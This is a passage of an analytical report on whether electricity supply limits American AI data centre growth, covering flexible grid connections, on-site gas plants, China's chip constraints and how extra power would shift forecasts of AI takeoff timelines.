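| 4 | 1.35 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 1.40 times | 3.9 times |

A real company owns some older chips and would replace those first, so its early growth would be somewhat faster. It could also replace chips sooner, but that would cost more. By EPRI's figures, the chips for 1 GW of AI capacity cost about $20 billion, so replacing a fifth of the world's 30 GW each year would cost about $120 billion a year in chips alone. Older buildings also may not suit the new chips. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and that liquid cooling is hard to add to a finished building.

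Software progress might also slow, because some improvements work better in larger training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations and 26 times more efficient in runs 30 times larger.

If this relationship held for software in general, growing training runs fourfold a year would by itself multiply measured software efficiency by about 1.8 a year. Growing them only 1.4 times a year would multiply it by 1.15. The software gain would then fall from 2.8 to about 1.8 times a year, and effective compute would grow 2.5 times a year instead of 3.9. This estimate is speculative because the experiments were billions of times smaller than a leading model's training run. Epoch AI also thinks that much recent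 progress came from better data, which may depend less on scale. A company could also keep its largest run growing for a while by giving it a bigger share of a fixed power supply.

Researchers also need computing to find improvements. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, so testing them takes a lot of computing. Under a freeze, those tests would compete with paying customers for the same chips.

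The software rate is the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that software improves by a factor of 2 to 50 a year, with a best guess of 10. Under a freeze, effective compute would then grow by a factor of 2.8 to 70 a year, and the best guess gives 14. The lower part of the range is the safer guide because the estimates come from years when computing was also growing fast. If software improved only twofold and chips were replaced slowly, effective compute would still grow by a factor of about 2.2 in the first year.

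## Whether power is the limit that binds

Better chips and software would keep AI companies' effective compute growing even if they got no more power. Extra power adds to that growth only if power is what limits a company.

### How to recognise a binding constraint

A constraint is binding if loosening it would raise output while loosening any other limit would change nothing. Leaving aside buildings and money, a data centre's computing has two limits:

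computing = the smaller of what its chips can do and what its power supply can run

Suppose a company has 100 MW of power and chips that need 120 MW. Another 50 MW would let it use only 20 MW more, because all its chips would then be running. Its limit can shift from power to chips within a few months.

One test is how much a company would pay for one more megawatt. Blackmon's *CleanView Study* cites an estimate by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, that AI data centres earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) gives a round figure of $30 million per megawatt for building them, or $6 million a year if the company writes it off over five years. Electricity costs about $0.6 million a year per megawatt at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour.

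| The company's position | Gain from one more megawatt for a year |
|---|---|
| It owns the chips and building, and they stand idle | about $10 million |
| It can buy the chips but hasn't yet | about $4 million |
| It can't get any chips | nothing |

These figures are generous because revenue also has to pay for staff and research. Still, a company that pays a large premium to get power quickly probably has chips ready or on the way, whereas one with empty data halls that already have power is short of chips or customers.

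Comparing growth rates is a worse test, because AI uses only a few percent of American electricity and its use can grow much faster than total capacity. A Stanford course page marks energy as the bottleneck, with capacity growing 15% a year, compared with 28% for memory bandwidth and 45% for chip production. But the power of the largest AI sites has grown 2.3-fold a year.

### The case that power binds

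In March 2025 the Washington think tank CSIS described electricity supply as "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* bases this claim mainly on how developers behave. They care more about "speed-to-power", the time a site waits for electricity, than about the price of power or land. CSIS argues that even chips are a lesser constraint, because the big cloud companies can't power the ones they already have. That would put these companies in the top row of the table, but CSIS doesn't say how many chips are idle.

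CSIS also explains how the United States could run short of power despite building more plants. American generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and early 2025, to 1,318 GW, but much of the growth was wind and solar, while coal plants closed. PJM counts on 84% of a coal plant's rated power when demand peaks, but only 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. If those ratios are applied to the whole country, dependable capacity has been flat since 2010 and may have fallen. The mix of new plants hasn't changed much, since wind, solar and batteries are expected to make up 92% of the capacity added in 2026, according to *Powering AI data centers with free market reforms*, a Washington Examiner opinion article.

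SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, subtracts peak demand and required reserves from dependable supply. It finds almost no spare capacity for new load now and a deficit by 2027. This is consistent with the Duke study's 76 GW of headroom, because SemiAnalysis measures room for load that never switches off. If both are right, firm connections will become very hard to get while flexible ones remain possible.

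CSIS reports waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, the local utility told Vantage Data Centers that it couldn't connect a Virginia site for many years. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines and has run the site on them since September 2025. Works in Progress reports that ERCOT expects to be short of power in the summer of 2028, and that 62% of data centres are considering off-grid supply.

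Complaints about a shortage of computing are weaker evidence that power is the limit, because a lack of chips, power or finished buildings could each cause the shortage. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that demand for computing exceeded what the company's data centres could supply, and would do so well into 2027.

### The case that it mostly does not

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power would delay American data centres by months rather than years. Its view had changed somewhat since 2024, when it expected power to be the first limit on the largest training runs by 2030, ahead of chip manufacturing.

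The later argument starts from cost. Chips in a leading data centre cost about ten times as much as its power, so tripling the price of power would raise their combined cost by only 18% (from 11 units to 13). In the example above, tripling the price adds $1.2 million a year per megawatt. A company with idle chips could pay that premium for eight years and still gain overall if it opened one year sooner. If it hadn't bought the chips yet, it would break even at about three and a half years.

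Epoch AI also argues that flat American electricity supply doesn't prove the country can't build more. Demand was flat too, and the real price of electricity barely moved for 20 years. If regulation had been blocking supply that customers wanted, the price should have risen.

Finally, Epoch AI adds up the ways to meet 100 GW of AI demand by 2030:

| Source | Time to build | Epoch AI's count by about 2030 |
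|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle gas plants, which reuse their waste heat | 36 to 48 months from order | over 100 GW of new US gas of all kinds, of which planners would count on about 80% |
| Small gas turbines derived from jet engines | 18 to 24 months, sometimes at over 50% more cost | included above |
| Solar | 5 to 7 years with an ordinary grid connection, about 2 years off-grid | 200 GW, equivalent to about 40 GW of data centre supply |
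| Batteries | | 100 GW |
| Flexible demand | | 76 to 126 GW |

GE Vernova and Siemens, the two manufacturers that gave targets, plan to make about 245 GW of gas turbines between 2026 and 2030. Epoch AI estimates that American customers provide around 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If turbine sales are split the same way, about 70 GW would go to American buyers of every kind, including utilities replacing old plants. Mitsubishi Heavy, the third large maker, would add to that. The United States has built faster before, adding over 220 GW of gas plants from 2001 to 2005, according to CSIS. The batteries store power but don't produce any, and the solar estimate depends on developers getting permits and clearing connection queues.

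Even if power is cheap, a shortage of it can limit AI scaling, just as a missing part that costs a few dollars can stop a car factory. Whether it does depends on how much dependable power companies can buy within two or three years. CSIS expected a turbine ordered in early 2025 to start running in 2030 or later. Epoch AI expects AI companies to outbid other buyers for places in the turbine queue. If both are right, AI companies would get their power at the expense of the buyers they displaced, while the country's total supply would grow little.

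Levitt and Giuffre of S&P Global expect data centres to outgrow the grid's plants and lines in most places. They think suppliers will still meet the demand, but will charge a premium for power in the grid's tightest hours and for power that can be delivered quickly without the grid.

### Power plants at the data centre

The growth of on-site gas since then favours Epoch AI's view. In March 2026, BloombergNEF counted 2 GW operating at data centres worldwide and about 7.5 GW under construction (Bloomberg, *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026). By the autumn, Cleanview counted 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction in the US alone (Newsroom America, *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants*, 2026). Cleanview had earlier forecast 3 GW by the end of the year. Between June and October, the capacity under construction roughly quadrupled,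 and Anthropic went from an insignificant buyer to one of the largest (Thomas, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, 2026).

The announced totals are much larger and much less reliable. Cleanview counts 115 GW in the US. BloombergNEF counts 165 GW, and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) says this isn't a construction forecast. Human Progress cites 189 GW from Global Energy Monitor. It also cites an estimate by Michael Thomas, Cleanview's founder, that about 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically reached operation.

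Amazon's project in Pecos County, Texas, is among the largest. Thomas (2026) reported in *Scoop* in August that Amazon had acquired the site, GW Ranch, for a data centre campus with no grid connection at first. The permits allow 35 turbines rated at 7.65 GW in total, but list normal output as 5 GW. Amazon intends to switch to grid power when a connection is available. Until this year, all its data centres ran on the grid.

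Part of the gap between GW Ranch's 7.65 GW rating and its normal output of 5 GW is probably spare equipment. An off-grid site needs its own backup turbines because it can't draw on hundreds of other plants when a turbine breaks, as a site on the grid can. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that gas plants are typically offline for a third or more of the year, and GW Ranch's normal output is about a third below its rating. At that ratio, each gigawatt of off-grid supply requires about 1.5 GW of turbines.

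Developers also struggle to buy turbines. Manufacturers have quoted delivery times of five to seven years, according to the American Public Power Association. Smaller machines arrive sooner, and developers have used truck-mounted generators and turbines designed for aircraft and warships. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way. But the small machines burn more gas per unit of electricity, so the shortage of efficient turbines makes off-grid power both dirtier and more expensive.

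GW Ranch has a permit to emit 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Emitting that much would make it the country's largest single source of greenhouse gases, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres* (2026), but companies rarely emit all that their permits allow. If the permit assumes that every turbine runs at full power, generating 5 GW would release about 22 million tons a year.

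Neighbours notice the local effects more. Gas plants emit fine particles, nitrogen oxides, formaldehyde and benzene, according to Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico's power capacity*. Fine particles and nitrogen oxides harm the heart and lungs. Researchers found higher nitrogen dioxide in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's turbines. People living a few hundred feet from Vantage's turbines in Virginia compare the sound to jet engines. Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF warns that plants built as a stopgap may stay in use for decades.

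### What flexibility adds beyond what companies would build anyway

On-site gas limits the value of a flexible grid connection, since no company will wait longer or pay more for the connection than for its own plant. A flexible site might open in about two years, but a company that already has small turbines on order could start just as soon without the grid. Connecting would save that company mostly equipment and fuel. To keep computing through every cut in grid power, a flexible site needs backup for its full load in the worst hours, but the backup runs for about 85 hours a year in the Duke study's 0.25% case, while an off-grid plant runs all year.

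Without flexible connections, by a rough estimate, US data centres would gain 50 to 69 GW of new power supply from 2027 to 2030. The grid would provide 40 GW if it kept connecting them at its record pace of about 10 GW a year. On-site plants would add 10 GW if only those now under construction were finished, assuming GW Ranch's ratio of output to rating. The on-site total would be 29 GW if 30% of the other plants on Cleanview's list also opened.

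Flexible connections would add to this only where the developer wouldn't otherwise have built its own plant. Cleanview found that sites planning their own power made up about 30% of planned American capacity in early 2026, so the estimate reduces each figure for room on the grid by 30%. The upper limit on that room is about 50 GW, half of the industry alliance's 100 GW, following Johnson and colleagues' regional model.

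| Case | Room for flexible sites | Net addition | Share of the 50 to 69 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only SPP offers fast flexible connections | 8 GW | 6 GW | 8 to 11% |
| Most grids offer them, but other customers' growth takes half the room | 25 GW | 18 GW | 25 to 35% |
| Flexible sites get all the practical room | 50 GW | 35 GW | 51 to 70% |

An outcome between the first two rows, 6 to 18 GW, seems most likely. Even the second row requires PJM, MISO and ERCOT to offer terms that they hadn't settled by December 2026, and the third would need ordinary demand to stop growing. Flexibility would add less if a shortage of transformers or electricians holds the grid to 10 GW a year, because flexible sites would then displace firm ones. It would matter more if turbine deliveries slip, since fewer off-grid plants would open.

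The additional gigawatts would also come when power is most likely to limit AI scaling. Epoch AI thinks suppliers will respond to high prices, but turbine factories and power lines take years to expand, so the response will be weakest before about 2028.

### China: power without enough chips

China is an example of a country that has the power but lacks the chips. It connected 429 GW of new generation in 2024, about ten times as much as the US, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of that, but the 54 GW of new coal and gas plants alone exceeded the US total. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) presents this building programme as China's edge over the US in AI.

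Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much computing equipment the buildings could hold. Moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running. To estimate the number of chips, they assumed that Huawei fills each building with the chip models it had been selling four months earlier.

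Researchers found about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation. Together these match the computing power of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

Power doesn't explain why Huawei's Horinger site has so much less computing capacity than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's computing equipment draws 170 MW, or 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent. Colossus 1, an older American site, needed about 1,390 watts per H100 equivalent in early 2025. Matching Colossus 2 with Huawei's present equipment would take about 2.4 GW, 14 times as much power as Horinger's equipment draws now. China connected that much new generation every two days in 2024, or every 16 days counting only coal and gas. The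 same expansion would need about 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 to all its customers by the end of March 2026.

Cheap power makes up for some of a chip's inefficiency, so Huawei can run chips that use 50% more energy per calculation without worrying much about the bill. But cheap power can't make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, using 351 MW.

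Other evidence points the same way. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese buyers want more than it can make (Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Nvidia produces an estimated 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei (Somala and Bye (2026), *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). American export controls restrict Huawei's access to high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's usable memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. DeepSeek reportedly plans a cluster of at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia (TechNode (2026), *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*). At the performance Epoch AI assumes for those chips, the cluster would match about 78,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger.

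Importing chips would test whether power limits China's AI capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If China had enough spare power to run them, its AI capacity would jump without any new power plants.

None of this proves that the US has enough power. American companies buy most of Nvidia's output and build where new grid power arrives more slowly, so they are much more likely than Chinese companies to have chips they can't yet power. Flexible connections would be worth little in China today, but more if the export controls ended.

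### Limits that flexibility can't loosen

Chip supply would limit American companies too if they solved their power problem quickly enough. The middle case above adds 18 GW by 2030. Filling it would take 60% as much AI hardware, measured by power, as existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Chip makers are expanding fast, so they could supply that much over four years, but the IEA expects high-bandwidth memory to stay scarce through at least 2027. A faster grid connection would therefore help most in some of the same years that chips are hardest to get.

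At $30 billion per gigawatt, those 18 GW would also cost about $540 billion. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, American AI capital spending was running at $400 billion a year in late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to earn only $20 billion that year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts their combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. Investors therefore have more reason to fund the next sites than they had a year ago, but they can still change their minds. Epoch AI warned in April that the war in Iran could slow construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf states. Opening a site earlier brings its revenue forward, which helps a company that has already raised the money.

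Local consent may be the hardest of these limits to overcome with money. A former US congressman argues in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* that Americans are unlikely to pay for a modern grid, or accept nuclear plants near their homes, for a technology that many of them expect to take their jobs. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

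Opponents of data centers cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B. Flexible connections could ease some of these concerns, since they need fewer new power lines than firm connections and lead to far less gas being burned near people's homes than off-grid plants do. They don't change how much water a site uses. Where a county restricts construction, developers can't use its spare grid capacity, however flexible their demand is.

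## From gigawatts to forecasts of AI takeoff

Flexible connections would probably add 6 to 18 GW of power for American data centres by 2030. How much sooner that would bring advanced AI depends on how AI capabilities grow with computing power, which forecasters have tried to model.

### The start of takeoff and its length

Takeoff is the period in which AI capability rises from roughly human level to far beyond it, though forecasters define its start and end differently. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy starts earlier, when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, and ends when it could do all of them. Davidson's median estimate for this period was about three years.

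When takeoff starts and how long it lasts are separate forecasts. Two people can agree that AI will match human researchers in 2029 but disagree about whether superintelligence will follow in six months or ten years. Extra power could make takeoff start sooner if it arrives beforehand, or shorten takeoff if it arrives partway through.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses more specific milestones. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

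### Three uses of computing

In research and development, AI companies use computing to train their final models, run experiments to find better algorithms, and run AI agents that write code and do research. A power limit affects all three because they run on the same kinds of chips.

Most models combine these uses through effective compute. They usually describe software progress with an equation of this form:

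growth rate of software = constant × effort<sup>λ</sup> ÷ software<sup>β</sup>

If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. If β is above 0, improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The models differ mainly in what counts as effort.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. Their forecast counts only the computing used for experiments as an input to software progress, so in the long run software grows at λ/β times the growth rate of that computing. In their model, if growth in computing halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

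They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing slows around 2028. AI that can complete a month-long task 50% of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single relationship between computing and time horizon explained 91% of the variation, though gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

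The AI Futures Project's model defines effort more broadly to include human and AI coders, the ability to choose good experiments, and the computing to run them. A power limit affects the model's forecasts through its assumed growth in computing. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the model so that a better algorithm helps only once a company has used computing to train with it. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model and gave training compute more influence during takeoff.

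A simpler forecast in the same update assumes that the speed-up AI gives to coders, minus 1, grows exponentially, with no input for computing power. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a 2x speed-up in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a 20x speed-up for an Automated Coder. Going from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A power shortage would change this date only if it slowed the trend.

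Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. Investment pays for computing, which is used to train and run AI systems that automate tasks. Automation raises output, which pays for more investment. The model also makes rapid expansion costly, so one could represent a power shortage as a higher cost of adding computing quickly. By default it predicts 23% economic growth in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Epoch AI added three optional features that slow growth, none of which concerns power. They account for developers capturing only part of the value of their research, uncertainty among investors, and the difficulty of moving workers into new jobs.

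METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is deliberately simple, with 8 parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. If computing and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the METR model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

### How much longer growth could last

Suppose the power available for AI doubles every year until it reaches a ceiling of *C* gigawatts and then stops growing. Flexible connections raise the ceiling by *H* gigawatts, so growth continues for a little longer:

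extra growth time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *H*/*C*)

Ostrovsky's trend implies about 100 GW for American AI data centres in 2030. If power were capped at that level, the Duke study's full 76 GW would extend growth by log<sub>2</sub>(1.76) = 0.82 years, or about ten months, assuming power use doubles every year. A quarter of that, 19 GW, is just above the likely range of 6 to 18 GW and would add about three months.

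| Extra headroom | Ceiling of 50 GW | Ceiling of 100 GW | Ceiling of 200 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GW | 2.0 months | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |
| 19 GW | 5.6 months | 3.0 months | 1.6 months |
| 76 GW | 16 months | 9.8 months | 5.6 months |

The months of growth that extra power adds are proportional to the doubling time. The power of the largest AI sites has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace 76 GW would add eight months of growth. With a two-year doubling time, it would add 20 months. In both cases, AI companies would have 76% more power than otherwise.

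A one-time gain delays the limit so briefly because each doubling needs as much new capacity as companies have built in all the years before. Going from 50 GW to 100 GW takes 50 GW of new capacity, and doubling again the next year takes another 100 GW. Four years of yearly doubling from 100 GW would require 1,500 GW of extra headroom, more than the country's total generating capacity of about 1,300 GW.

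The formula also assumes that power is the limit on growth. Epoch AI instead expects growth in computing to slow because investors prefer to expand in steps, checking the returns before paying for the next one, and because bigger projects take longer to build. If money stops growth at 100 GW, power headroom above that would not add to growth.

### How much sooner AI would reach a given level

Ten more months of growth in power do not make AI arrive ten months sooner. After the ceiling, companies still gain from better chips and software, so a company with less power can reach the same capability later. The time saved depends on how fast effective compute grows once power has stopped growing:

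time saved = log(1 + *H*/*C*) ÷ log(yearly growth)

With power frozen, effective compute would grow about 3.9-fold a year at a cautious rate of software progress, or 14-fold at Epoch AI's best guess. Both figures assume that software keeps improving at its usual pace. If software progress depends on growth in computing, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, it slows sharply once power stops growing. Computing then grows only about 1.4-fold a year, from better chips, so the extra power is equivalent to a longer period of growth.

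| Progress after a 100 GW ceiling | 6 GW extra | 19 GW extra | 76 GW extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software improves 10 times a year | 0.3 months | 0.8 months | 2.6 months |
| Software improves 2.8 times a year | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 5 months |
| Software depends entirely on growth in computing | 2 months | 6 months | 20 months |

In the last row, the best case for flexible connections, AI progress has become slow. The row also assumes that power never grows again. If the grid and on-site plants still added 15 GW a year, roughly the pace they would reach without flexible connections, the 20 months would fall to about 14 and then keep shrinking.

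More computing could also shorten takeoff. If increasing every input to research by 19% makes research at most 19% faster, a 12-month takeoff would still last at least 10 months. For 76 GW, the minimum is just under 7 months. The true effect is probably smaller, because the number of human researchers would not grow and some of their experiments would overlap.

### Can research labour stand in for computing?

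AI that does research adds labour, but researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour can replace experiments, AI researchers could keep progress accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. If it can't, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and more power would speed up their work.

Economists measure how easily labour can replace computing with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a delivery firm needs one driver per lorry. Between 0 and 1, adding labour with computing fixed raises output only up to a ceiling. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. If labour and computing contribute equally at the start and σ is below 1, unlimited labour can multiply research output by at most 2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>.

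| σ | Source of the value | Most that unlimited labour could multiply output |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting frontier-scale experiments | 1 time |
| 0.61 | GATE's standard value | 3 times |
| 0.83 | The top of GATE's range | 30 times |
| Above 1 | Whitfill and Wu's baseline | No limit |

The first and last rows come from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their baseline model finds that labour and computing are strong substitutes. Their second model accounts for the growing amount of computing needed for experiments at the scale of the largest training runs. If a company's computing and its largest training run both triple, it can run no more near-full-scale tests than before. Under this model, labour and computing look like strong complements. Whitfill and Wu say their data on research computing and wages are limited,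 so the paper can't establish which model is right.

GATE's values of σ describe substitution between tasks in the economy, so applying them to AI research is an extrapolation. Still, they show why the dispute is hard to settle by compromise, since raising σ from 0.61 to 0.83 raises the ceiling tenfold.

Tom's Hardware summarises two views on whether a lack of computing would slow an explosion in AI software. Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, thinks it might not do so until the late stages. Epoch AI replies that if labour and computing are complements, progress driven by software alone stalls when it runs out of computing.

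Even if labour can replace experiments, progress accelerates by itself only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Forethought measures this with a returns parameter, *r*, which corresponds to λ/β in the software equation. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, and this gain supplies the next doubling of effort. If *r* is below 1, progress slows.

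*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of *r*, which range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, just above the 2 needed.

Tadepalli also argues that self-sustaining acceleration requires fast enough progress both in AI's efficiency and in the range of research tasks it can do. If AI gets much more efficient at the tasks it can already do but doesn't learn the others, the human researchers doing the remaining tasks limit the pace. If it learns new tasks without getting more efficient, a fixed supply of chips runs the same number of AI workers, who must cover more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, though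 Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency gains contributed most to the uncertainty in the outcome.

Tadepalli's condition for acceleration does not depend on the amount of computing. More power would give a company more AI researchers and let it reach acceleration sooner, but wouldn't turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. However, the model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, a power limit would slow progress mainly by restricting that computing.

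### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR published a direct test in November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They reviewed internal test results, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

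METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. This weakens Todd's suggestion earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an unusually large increase in training compute might lie behind Anthropic's Mythos model.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

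The finding bears on whether labour can substitute for computing. If σ were close to 0 and experiments were already the bottleneck, AI researchers could hardly have sped up progress without more computing for experiments. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That is below the ceiling of 3 times for σ = 0.61, so it fits both GATE's value and the view that labour and computing are substitutes. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but one could appear later, as AI labour grows faster than the computing available for experiments.

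### How the 2025 forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* described a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before full automation. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

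The METR report then moved the forecasts earlier again. Even under its most aggressive assumptions, the group had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The group estimated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, all the post's authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

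Other readers of the report drew somewhat different conclusions. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

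These revisions are much larger than most of the effects flexible power could have. New evidence about software research moved Kokotajlo's forecast by about a year in three months. In the two rows of the table where software keeps its usual pace, the likely 6 to 18 GW saves less than two months.

### When a few months could matter

A short delay has larger consequences if AI is about to take over AI research. If research then ran ten times faster, three months would bring as much progress as 30 months at the old rate. A company that reached this point three months before its rivals could gain a large lead.

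Chinese developers are short of chips, so extra room on the American grid would slightly widen the American lead if American companies have chips waiting for power. American companies with flexible sites would also gain at the expense of those without them.

Leading AI companies can also get more computing without a higher national power ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that together they use less than half of the world's AI computing. Buying up the rest would more than double their supply, a larger gain than the 76% that the Duke study's headroom would add to a 100 GW ceiling. They couldn't get all of it, since other users want it too, but their computing can still grow well beyond what national growth in power would suggest.

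METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without a matching rise in training compute, which supports the view that progress comes mainly from software. Power would still matter if that were true, because AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do their experiments. As companies hand more research to AI, it will use more of their electricity. Epoch AI says the planned expansion of computing could support more AI agents than the US has workers, but power would still limit how many a company could run.

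### Conclusions that hold across the models

In all of these models, the effect of extra power depends on how much it increases computing relative to what companies already have, so ten gigawatts matters less in 2030 than in 2027. The likely 6 to 18 GW of extra power brings a given level of AI forward by weeks or months in every case. The speedup reaches about half a year only if software progress depends entirely on growth in computing and power otherwise stops growing.

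The models also all show that a lasting change in the growth rate of computing has a much bigger effect than a one-time gain. In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, slower growth after 2028 delays a milestone by four years. To prevent such a delay, the country would need to build power plants, power lines and chip factories faster, year after year.

Flexible connections could have the most effect on a takeoff that begins between about 2029 and 2031, if power is then the binding constraint. A site that agreed to power cuts in December 2026 would probably open around the end of 2028. If takeoff begins in 2027, as the AI Futures Project has forecast, few such sites would exist yet. If it begins in the 2030s, companies will have had time to build other power supplies.
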